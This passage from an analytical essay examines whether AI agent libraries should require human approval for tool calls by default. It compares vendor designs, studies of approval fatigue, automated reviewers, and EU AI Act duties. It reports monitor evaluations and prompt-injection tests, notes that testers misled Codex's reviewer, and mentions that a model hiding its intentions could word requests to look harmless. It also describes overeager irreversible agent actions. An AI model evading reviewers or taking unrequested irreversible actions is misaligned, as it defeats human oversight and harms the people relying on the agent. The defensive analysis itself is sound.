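The OpenAI Agents SDK's hosted MCP tool is probably the best existing comparison for developers. It runs without approval by default in TypeScript and should ask for approval by default in Python, while the vendor, tool and possible servers are the same. A researcher could collect public projects in both languages that connect to servers able to change something, and check how many require approval. If the default matters, more of the Python projects should require it, proportionally. However, the two groups of programmers may build different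 things. OpenAI's Python samples also waive approval, so projects that appear to have copied a sample would be worth counting separately.

An experiment could remove most of these doubts. Researchers would give a few hundred developers the same task, such as building the shop's support agent, and randomly assign each developer one of two copies of a library that differ only in their default approval setting. They would then ask each finished agent to cancel an order and check whether it waited for a person's approval. Both copies would need equally good documentation on approval, and neither could include sample code that turns it off. Developers in both groups might be more careless than usual because they have no real customers to lose, but any difference between the groups would come from the default or from chance.

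OpenAI could study how developers use approval settings without recruiting participants, because it receives every Responses API request that connects an MCP server, including any `require_approval` setting. It could count how many developers keep the default of asking for approval, how many set `"never"`, and how many start with the default and waive it after their first approval request.

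## What a library's default should be

Nobody has measured how much a library's default changes what developers build, but maintainers still have to choose one. Most have chosen to run tools without approval. They mostly document this default without arguing for it, so the case for it comes largely from what vendors have written about approval in their own coding agents.

### Running by default

A library's maintainers can't know which tools developers will add to it. If LangChain required approval by default, it would require it for `look_up_order` as well as `cancel_order`. In the API traffic that Anthropic classified, only 0.8% of actions appeared irreversible, so most of those approval requests would waste somebody's time.

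But not knowing what a tool does can also justify asking for approval. If a library's maintainers can't tell a look-up from a cancellation, they have no more reason to run both automatically than to ask before both. The developer using the library can tell them apart, and if the default is to ask, needs only one line of code to exempt `look_up_order`.

Many agents also work when nobody is there to answer. If the shop's agent handles returns overnight, a request for approval at 3 a.m. holds up the work until morning. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) describes this problem in Codex, where restrictions often make long background sessions impossible and agents halt every few minutes for permission to fetch google.com. But a developer who builds an agent to run unattended can say so in the settings. A missing setting looks the same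 whether the developer wanted the agent to work alone or forgot about approval.

A better argument for running tools without prompts is that narrow access often protects more than a prompt does. The shop could make `cancel_order` refuse any order that has shipped or is worth more than €50. That limit applies to every call, even when the manager is tired. In an illustrative sample of 10,000 Codex actions at OpenAI, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and needed no approval. But someone has to set up such limits, and Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxing as safe but high-maintenance, because each new capability needs configuring. Most libraries run the developer's functions with whatever access the developer's program has, so a developer who configures nothing gets neither a prompt nor a limit. The argument therefore supports restricting access by default, but only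 weakly supports skipping prompts when access is unrestricted.

### Prompts that people approve unread

The most serious objection to asking by default is that people stop reading the prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. That figure is weak evidence of this by itself, since most commands are harmless and a careful reviewer would approve them too. OpenAI's automated reviewer, for example, approves about 99% of the requests it receives.

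Anthropic's experiment is more informative. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The testers blocked it 143 times (13.6%). The classifier in Claude Code's auto mode, which replaces most prompts with automated review, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Human review of the commands the classifier allowed would have caught only six more.

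Fatigue explains part of this. Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. But even the fresh testers missed roughly five out of six, so many of them probably didn't understand the command or didn't care. They worked in an environment built for the study and had no project of their own to lose. Anthropic also published the result to support a change to its product. A shop manager with real customers might do much better than 13.6%, but assuming so would be rash.

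Frequent prompts also lead people to switch them off too broadly. By June 2026, nearly half of Claude Code's active command-line users had written a rule that approves some shell commands in advance, and many of those rules cover anything run through Python or Node, which is close to allowing everything. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of users at OpenAI had also allowed every command that starts with `python`. One configuration file always allowed a command that starts Codex without restrictions. Anthropic sets aside such broad rules while auto mode is on, so that the commands still go to the classifier.

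How much of this applies to a library depends on how many prompts remain after the developer has configured it. Suppose the shop's agent makes 200 look-ups and five cancellations a day. If every call needs approval, the manager gets 205 requests and will soon stop reading them. Exempting `look_up_order` reduces that to five. People seem more willing to reject requests they can judge. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans presented for approval, against 3% of permission prompts, though some of those plans were probably poor rather than dangerous.

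In *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem*, Wang, Li and Tian similarly argue that human approval is necessary but broken in its current form. They compare it to browser warnings about insecure websites, which most people used to ignore. Researchers kept those warnings but simplified the wording, showed them less often and made the safe choice automatic.

Fatigue is therefore a strong argument against asking about every call forever, but a weaker one against asking only until the developer has made a decision about a tool. The risk of asking by default is that a developer with forty tools will exempt them all with an asterisk, which has the same effect as running by default but takes one extra line of code.

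### Asking by default

Suppose that four of those forty tools can do lasting damage. If tools run by default, the developer has to remember to flag those four. If the library asks for approval by default, the developer has to exempt the other 36, which is more work. But the developer will notice a forgotten exemption in the first test and may miss a forgotten flag. Developers are more likely to forget a setting than to choose the wrong one, so a library's default should make forgotten settings easy to notice.

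The two mistakes also differ in how much harm they can do. If the agent waits unnecessarily before a refund, the shop can pay the customer an hour later. If it refunds the wrong customer, the money may be gone. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, recommends human approval before any high-impact action. It also recommends making systems "fail-safe by default", so that agents stop and pass uncertain cases to a person. The guidance doesn't discuss the settings of individual libraries, but a tool that nobody has classified is a fair example of an uncertain case.

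Another reason to ask is that the operators of outside tools can add to them or change them without notice. Anthropic chose a stricter default for MCP tools because of this concern. The agencies have a similar concern about checking permissions only when a system starts, because an attacker can exploit an old approval. The argument is weaker for `cancel_order`, which changes only when someone at the shop edits it. A prompt helps only if the person notices the change, and a manager who has approved `track_parcel` fifty times may not see that the fifty-first request includes a phone number.

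Finally, if a library requires approval by default, a developer has to add a line of code to waive it. A colleague can question `"never"` during a review, and after an accident the team can look up who wrote it and when. If tools run without approval by default, the reviewer has to notice that a line is missing. The line is weaker evidence of a deliberate choice if the developer pasted it from a vendor's quickstart.

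### Designs in between

A library can have different defaults for different tools. Suppose a developer at the shop adds `refund_order`, an ordinary function, without specifying whether it needs approval, and the delivery company adds `redirect_parcel` to its MCP server. The table compares how five intermediate designs would handle these two tools.

| Design | `refund_order` | `redirect_parcel` | At night, with nobody on duty |
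|---|---|---|---|
| No default | The program doesn't start | The program doesn't start, unless a setting covers the whole server | Follows the developer's choice |
| Default by type of tool | Runs | Asks | Outside tools wait, own functions run |
| Default from declared risk | Asks | Asks, unless a trusted label marks it as read-only | Undeclared and risky tools wait |
| Refusal when nobody can answer | Asks, or fails if the program has no way to ask | The same | Refuses the call and carries on |
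| Warning | Runs after a warning | Runs, perhaps after a warning | Runs |

#### Forcing a choice

With no default, the library would raise an error for any tool without an approval setting. Developers would discover a missing setting before the agent reaches customers, and the approach suits both unattended and supervised agents. None of the libraries compared earlier works this way, perhaps partly because every existing program would break on upgrading. Another problem is that developers tend to paste in whichever value makes the error disappear.

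The design also works poorly with outside servers. If the delivery company added a tool, the shop's agent would fail to start the next morning. To avoid this, the developer would set one value for the whole server, and if that value was `"never"`, the new tool would run without anyone having considered it.

#### Type and declared risk

Claude Managed Agents already sets its defaults by tool type. A library could similarly ask for approval before running shell commands or calling tools on outside servers, and run the developer's own functions without asking. It would then ask before calling `redirect_parcel` but not before calling `refund_order`, the tool that can cost the shop the most money.

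Declared risk works better here. If tools count as risky until their author declares them read-only, the developer only has to declare `look_up_order`, and `refund_order` requires approval because it has no declaration. MCP's annotations can carry such declarations between companies, though this raises problems of trust. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, Codex already uses annotations to help determine whether an MCP call needs approval.

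A single label for a whole tool is too crude when the harm depends on the arguments. A tool called `update_order` might correct a spelling mistake in an address or set the order's status to "cancelled". The OpenHands SDK, a library for coding agents, can rate each action as low, medium, high or unknown risk, and a policy such as `ConfirmRisky` determines whether to ask the user. The built-in analyser uses a language model to produce the rating. AWS (Amazon Web Services) warns against depending on a model that has read the same untrusted content as the request, because an attacker could write text that causes it to rate the action "low". It recommends using ordinary rules to decide, with a model's rating as an optional extra. For `update_order`, such a rule could require approval for any change to an order's status.

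#### Refusing and warning

The Claude Agent SDK already refuses calls when the developer has supplied no way to approve them. In the shop, the overnight agent couldn't issue a refund but could still answer questions about deliveries. The developer should also tell the model what to say after a refused call, or it may tell the customer that a refund isn't possible when the agent just lacks permission to issue one.

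A library also needs a default for when approval code fails. In Strands, a dismissed prompt counts as a denial, and an error in the developer's prompt function aborts the run, according to Strands Agents' *strands.vended_interventions.hitl.hitl*. For errors in other policy checks, the developer can choose to raise the error again (the default), deny the call, or carry on as if the check had passed, according to Strands Agents' *strands.interventions.handler*.

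A warning is the easiest change to make in an existing library because it breaks nothing. At startup, LangChain could list every tool that has neither an approval requirement nor an explicit exemption. LatticeFlow's *Human Approval for High-Risk Actions (Claude Managed Agent)*, an outside check of this kind, scores an agent 1 if every enabled tool requires approval or is on a list of exemptions, and 0 otherwise. An agent with Anthropic's built-in tools at their default setting would score 0 unless someone changed the setting or exempted the tools. The check covers built-in and MCP tools, so it would probably miss `refund_order` if the shop supplied it as a custom tool. Users will also learn to ignore a warning that lists 36 harmless tools at every start, as they do with approval prompts.

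For a new library, the best choice is probably to combine declared risk with refusal. The library would run tools whose author has declared them read-only, ask for approval before running the rest, and refuse to run those if the program has no way to ask. This would require one declaration from the shop's developer and catch both new tools, as long as the library ignores read-only labels from servers that the developer hasn't chosen to trust. An older library could start with warnings and change the default in a major version, as LangChain plans to do with its per-call interrupts. The main uncertainty is how developers would react, since the default would achieve very little if most of them declared every tool read-only to avoid the questions.

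### Automated review

If people approve dangerous commands without reading them, and many agents run with nobody present, a model could review the commands instead. Three systems offer this, and they differ in what the reviewing model sees, when it intervenes and how much its performance has been measured.

#### The `auto` policy in Claude Managed Agents

Under `auto`, Anthropic's server evaluates each tool call before it runs. If the server classifies the call as safe, the tool runs. If it classifies the call as high-risk, the tool doesn't run, but the agent receives an error and the session continues. If the evaluation is inconclusive, the session pauses for a person to decide.

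The developer's program can't override a denial. If the server refused a legitimate cancellation, the shop's staff would have to cancel the order by hand.

The server bases its decision on the tool, its arguments, the agent's earlier calls and the user's intent, so it may allow a call in one session and deny the same call in another. Only the user messages that the developer's program sends count as intent, not text in a web page, a tool's result, an MCP server's response or a message from another thread of the session. So if the delivery company's server returned "the customer also wants order 456 cancelled", the review wouldn't treat it as a request from the user.

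This arrangement suits a developer who instructs an agent to work on their own files, because the person whose intent counts also bears the loss from a mistake. In the shop, the intent is the customer's, but the shop bears the loss. A customer who asks for an undeserved refund does intend to get it, and the review can't apply the shop's refund rules unless the shop has put them where the server takes them into account.

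#### The risk classifier in Strands

Strands' approval handler can also use a model to choose which calls a person sees. With `classifier=True`, an inner agent checks each call to a tool that isn't on the exemption list and sends only those it classifies as risky to a person. The shop's manager might see a €900 refund but not a €5 one.

According to Strands Agents' *strands.vended_interventions.hitl.classifier*, the inner agent by default has a general-purpose risk prompt and uses the same model as the agent it checks. A general prompt can't contain the shop's rules, such as whether €50 is a lot. Using the same model is convenient, but a misunderstanding or an attack that affects the agent may also affect its reviewer. The arguments under review can also contain text that a customer wrote, which is the situation that AWS, the maker of Strands, warns about.

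The developer can change the prompt and the model, or replace the classifier with their own function. For refunds, a function that compares the amount with a limit would be cheaper, faster and harder to fool. The trust option weakens the classifier because once a manager answers "t" to a small refund, Strands stops assessing the arguments of later refunds in that session, including the one for €900.

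#### Auto-review in Codex

OpenAI has published the most about its reviewer. Codex must request approval for anything the sandbox doesn't permit, such as reaching a blocked website or editing a file outside the project. With Auto-review, a separate agent answers these requests in place of the user. That agent receives the user's messages, the relevant tool calls and their output, and the exact action, but not the main agent's hidden reasoning. It can also look things up without changing anything.

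When the reviewer denies an action, Codex receives the reason and an instruction not to reach the same result by another route. It must either continue with a materially safer alternative or stop and ask the user. The turn ends after three denials in a row, or ten among its last 50 reviews. The user can approve one retry of a denied action, but the reviewer checks the retry too and may deny it again.

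In OpenAI's illustrative sample, 720 of the 10,000 actions needed to leave the sandbox. Auto-review approved 713 and denied seven. Codex found a safer way to continue in four of those seven cases and stopped for the user in three. With manual approval, the user would have received all 720 requests. Trębacz and colleagues also report these tests of the version that used GPT-5.4 Thinking:

| Test | Result |
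|---|---|
| Real requests to leave the sandbox that users had approved | Approved 99.1% |
| Synthetic cases of overeager actions, such as irreversible operations nobody asked for | Denied 90.3% |
| Synthetic prompt injections (instructions that an attacker hides in content the agent reads) that run code, steal secrets or upload data | Denied 99.3% |
| The same test with destructive deletions and data tampering included | Denied 90.2% |
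| Hard cases from MonitoringBench, counting a run as caught if the reviewer would reject any of its actions | Caught 96.1% |

The 90.3% is the most relevant figure for the shop, because cancelling the wrong order is an overeager action, not an attack. The reviewer let through nearly one in ten overeager actions. Some misses in the other tests may matter less than they seem to, since Trębacz and colleagues say most of the additional deletions and tampering the reviewer allowed weren't serious. The dangerous cases were synthetic, because real traffic inside OpenAI contains too few of them, and nobody knows how well the results carry over to refunds.

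OpenAI reports that testers found ways to mislead the reviewer into approving commands. The reviewer does not check actions inside the sandbox, and a model that was hiding its intentions could write a request that looks harmless. If a support agent's tools run outside any sandbox, there is no sandbox boundary to trigger a review, so its developer would first have to choose which calls to send to the reviewer.

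#### Comparing reviewers

Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test prompt injections against its own and OpenAI's coding agents in July 2026. The testers ran 72 scenarios ten times each. No attack succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol with Codex's Auto-review. Without Auto-review, 19.03% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol, so the reviewer stopped most of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. An average of only 0.09% succeeded against the Claude models even with permission checks off, so the test provides very little evidence about how well Anthropic's classifier works. OpenAI has since released a newer version of Auto-review.

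In a harder test, Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into real coding sessions. Anthropic's classifier missed 12% of the attacks before it was strengthened and 7% afterwards. Anthropic also compared real Claude Code sessions that its safety system had flagged. It found a seriously harmful action the user hadn't explicitly asked for in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose the mode themselves, and people who keep manual approval may be doing riskier work.

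All these results are for coding agents. They make it likely that a good model reviewer is better than a bored person at spotting a dangerous shell command. Wang, Li and Tian object that the reviewer doesn't see some of the relevant information, a problem that better models won't fix. If the shop's manager has promised a loyal customer a late refund by telephone, no reviewer can find that in the conversation. Their other evidence is out of date. In April 2026, none of the 21 products they examined relied on a model to check actions against the user's intent, but OpenAI released Auto-review that same month, and Anthropic made auto mode the default on several Claude Code plans in August.

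#### Off until somebody turns it on

Developers who install one of the libraries discussed here get automated review only if they set it up. In Strands, they have to add the approval handler and then turn on its classifier. In Codex, `approvals_reviewer` defaults to `user`, according to OpenAI's documentation, and OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* shows that the company explicitly turns on Auto-review in its own configuration. Applications built with OpenAI's libraries don't inherit Auto-review. The Claude Agent SDK starts in a mode that refuses unapproved calls, regardless of Claude Code's default on a given plan.

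The one partial exception is Claude Managed Agents, a hosted service where agents created in Anthropic's web console start with `auto`. The argument that a model will catch mistakes doesn't justify running tool calls by default in a library, because a newly installed library has no such model.

### Who answers for the setting

Vendors' documentation leaves the approval decision to the developer. Anthropic writes that the developer's application "is responsible for determining whether to run" a custom tool in Claude Managed Agents. OpenAI also leaves the decision to the application. Even for Claude Code's auto mode, Anthropic recommends that users review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

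This is fair for the tool itself, since only the shop's developer knows that `refund_order` moves money, and only the shop knows whether a manager is on duty at night. But the library's authors chose what happens when the setting is missing, and they chose it for every developer who never looks it up. It seems reasonable to hold them responsible for a default that is hard to find or fails silently, and to hold developers responsible for any waiver they wrote.

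The cybersecurity agencies' guidance similarly divides the work, addressing its advice on safe defaults mainly to vendors and to the organisations that operate agents. The agencies say that system designers or operators, not the agent, should decide when an action needs human approval. Automated review fits this advice only partly, because under `auto` the developer chooses the policy but a model determines whether a person sees the call. The agencies recommend having a second agent check tasks against policy, but they also want a person to approve high-stakes actions. Under this advice, the shop would require a person's approval for every refund and use automated review for less important tools. The guidance isn't binding. It also advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk tasks, so the shop would already be going against it by letting an agent issue refunds.

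#### The EU AI Act

The legal duties in the European Union's AI Act that matter here cover only high-risk systems and don't apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, published on 24 July 2026, postponed them. For the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring, it moved the date from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026). For AI in products such as machinery that other EU safety laws cover, Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* gives 2 August 2028.

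An agent that cancels orders would normally fall outside both groups. Suppose instead that a software company builds an agent on LangChain to screen job applicants, gives it a `reject_applicant` tool and sells it to the shop. The company is the provider of a high-risk system, and the shop is the deployer. Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee the system effectively while it is in use, according to the amended text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page. The provider can build the necessary measures into the system, identify measures for the deployer to take, or do both. For example, the company could require approval for `reject_applicant` in its own code, or tell the shop to turn approval on.

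Article 14 doesn't generally require approval before each action, but it does require that the people overseeing a system be able to disregard, override or reverse its output, and to stop it. For an email that rejects an applicant, prior approval may be the only practical way to meet that requirement, since nobody can unsend the email. The provider must also enable overseers to stay aware of their tendency to rely too much on the system. Fifty approvals that a manager clicked without reading would be weak evidence of effective oversight. The article goes further only for remote biometric identification, where at least two competent people must confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, with exceptions for areas such as law enforcement.

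The law places lighter duties on the library's authors. Under Article 25(4), a company that supplies tools, services or components for a high-risk system must make a written agreement with the provider. According to the European Commission's *Article 25* page, this agreement must specify the information, capabilities, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply. CERRE, a Brussels research centre, says in *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026) that the purpose is to ensure that providers who depend on other companies' inputs can meet their own obligations. A vendor of a hosted agent service would probably have to explain what its service does when an approval setting is missing, because the provider can't design human oversight without knowing that. The article doesn't specify which default the vendor should choose.

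Article 25(4) exempts publicly available tools and components under a free and open-source licence, unless they are general-purpose AI models. LangChain and Strands are open source, so the recruitment company couldn't use the article to demand anything from their developers. The European Commission's *Recital 89* page adds only that such developers should be encouraged to document their work. From December 2027, if LangChain ran `reject_applicant` without approval because nobody had configured an approval setting, the recruitment company would be responsible for the missing oversight.
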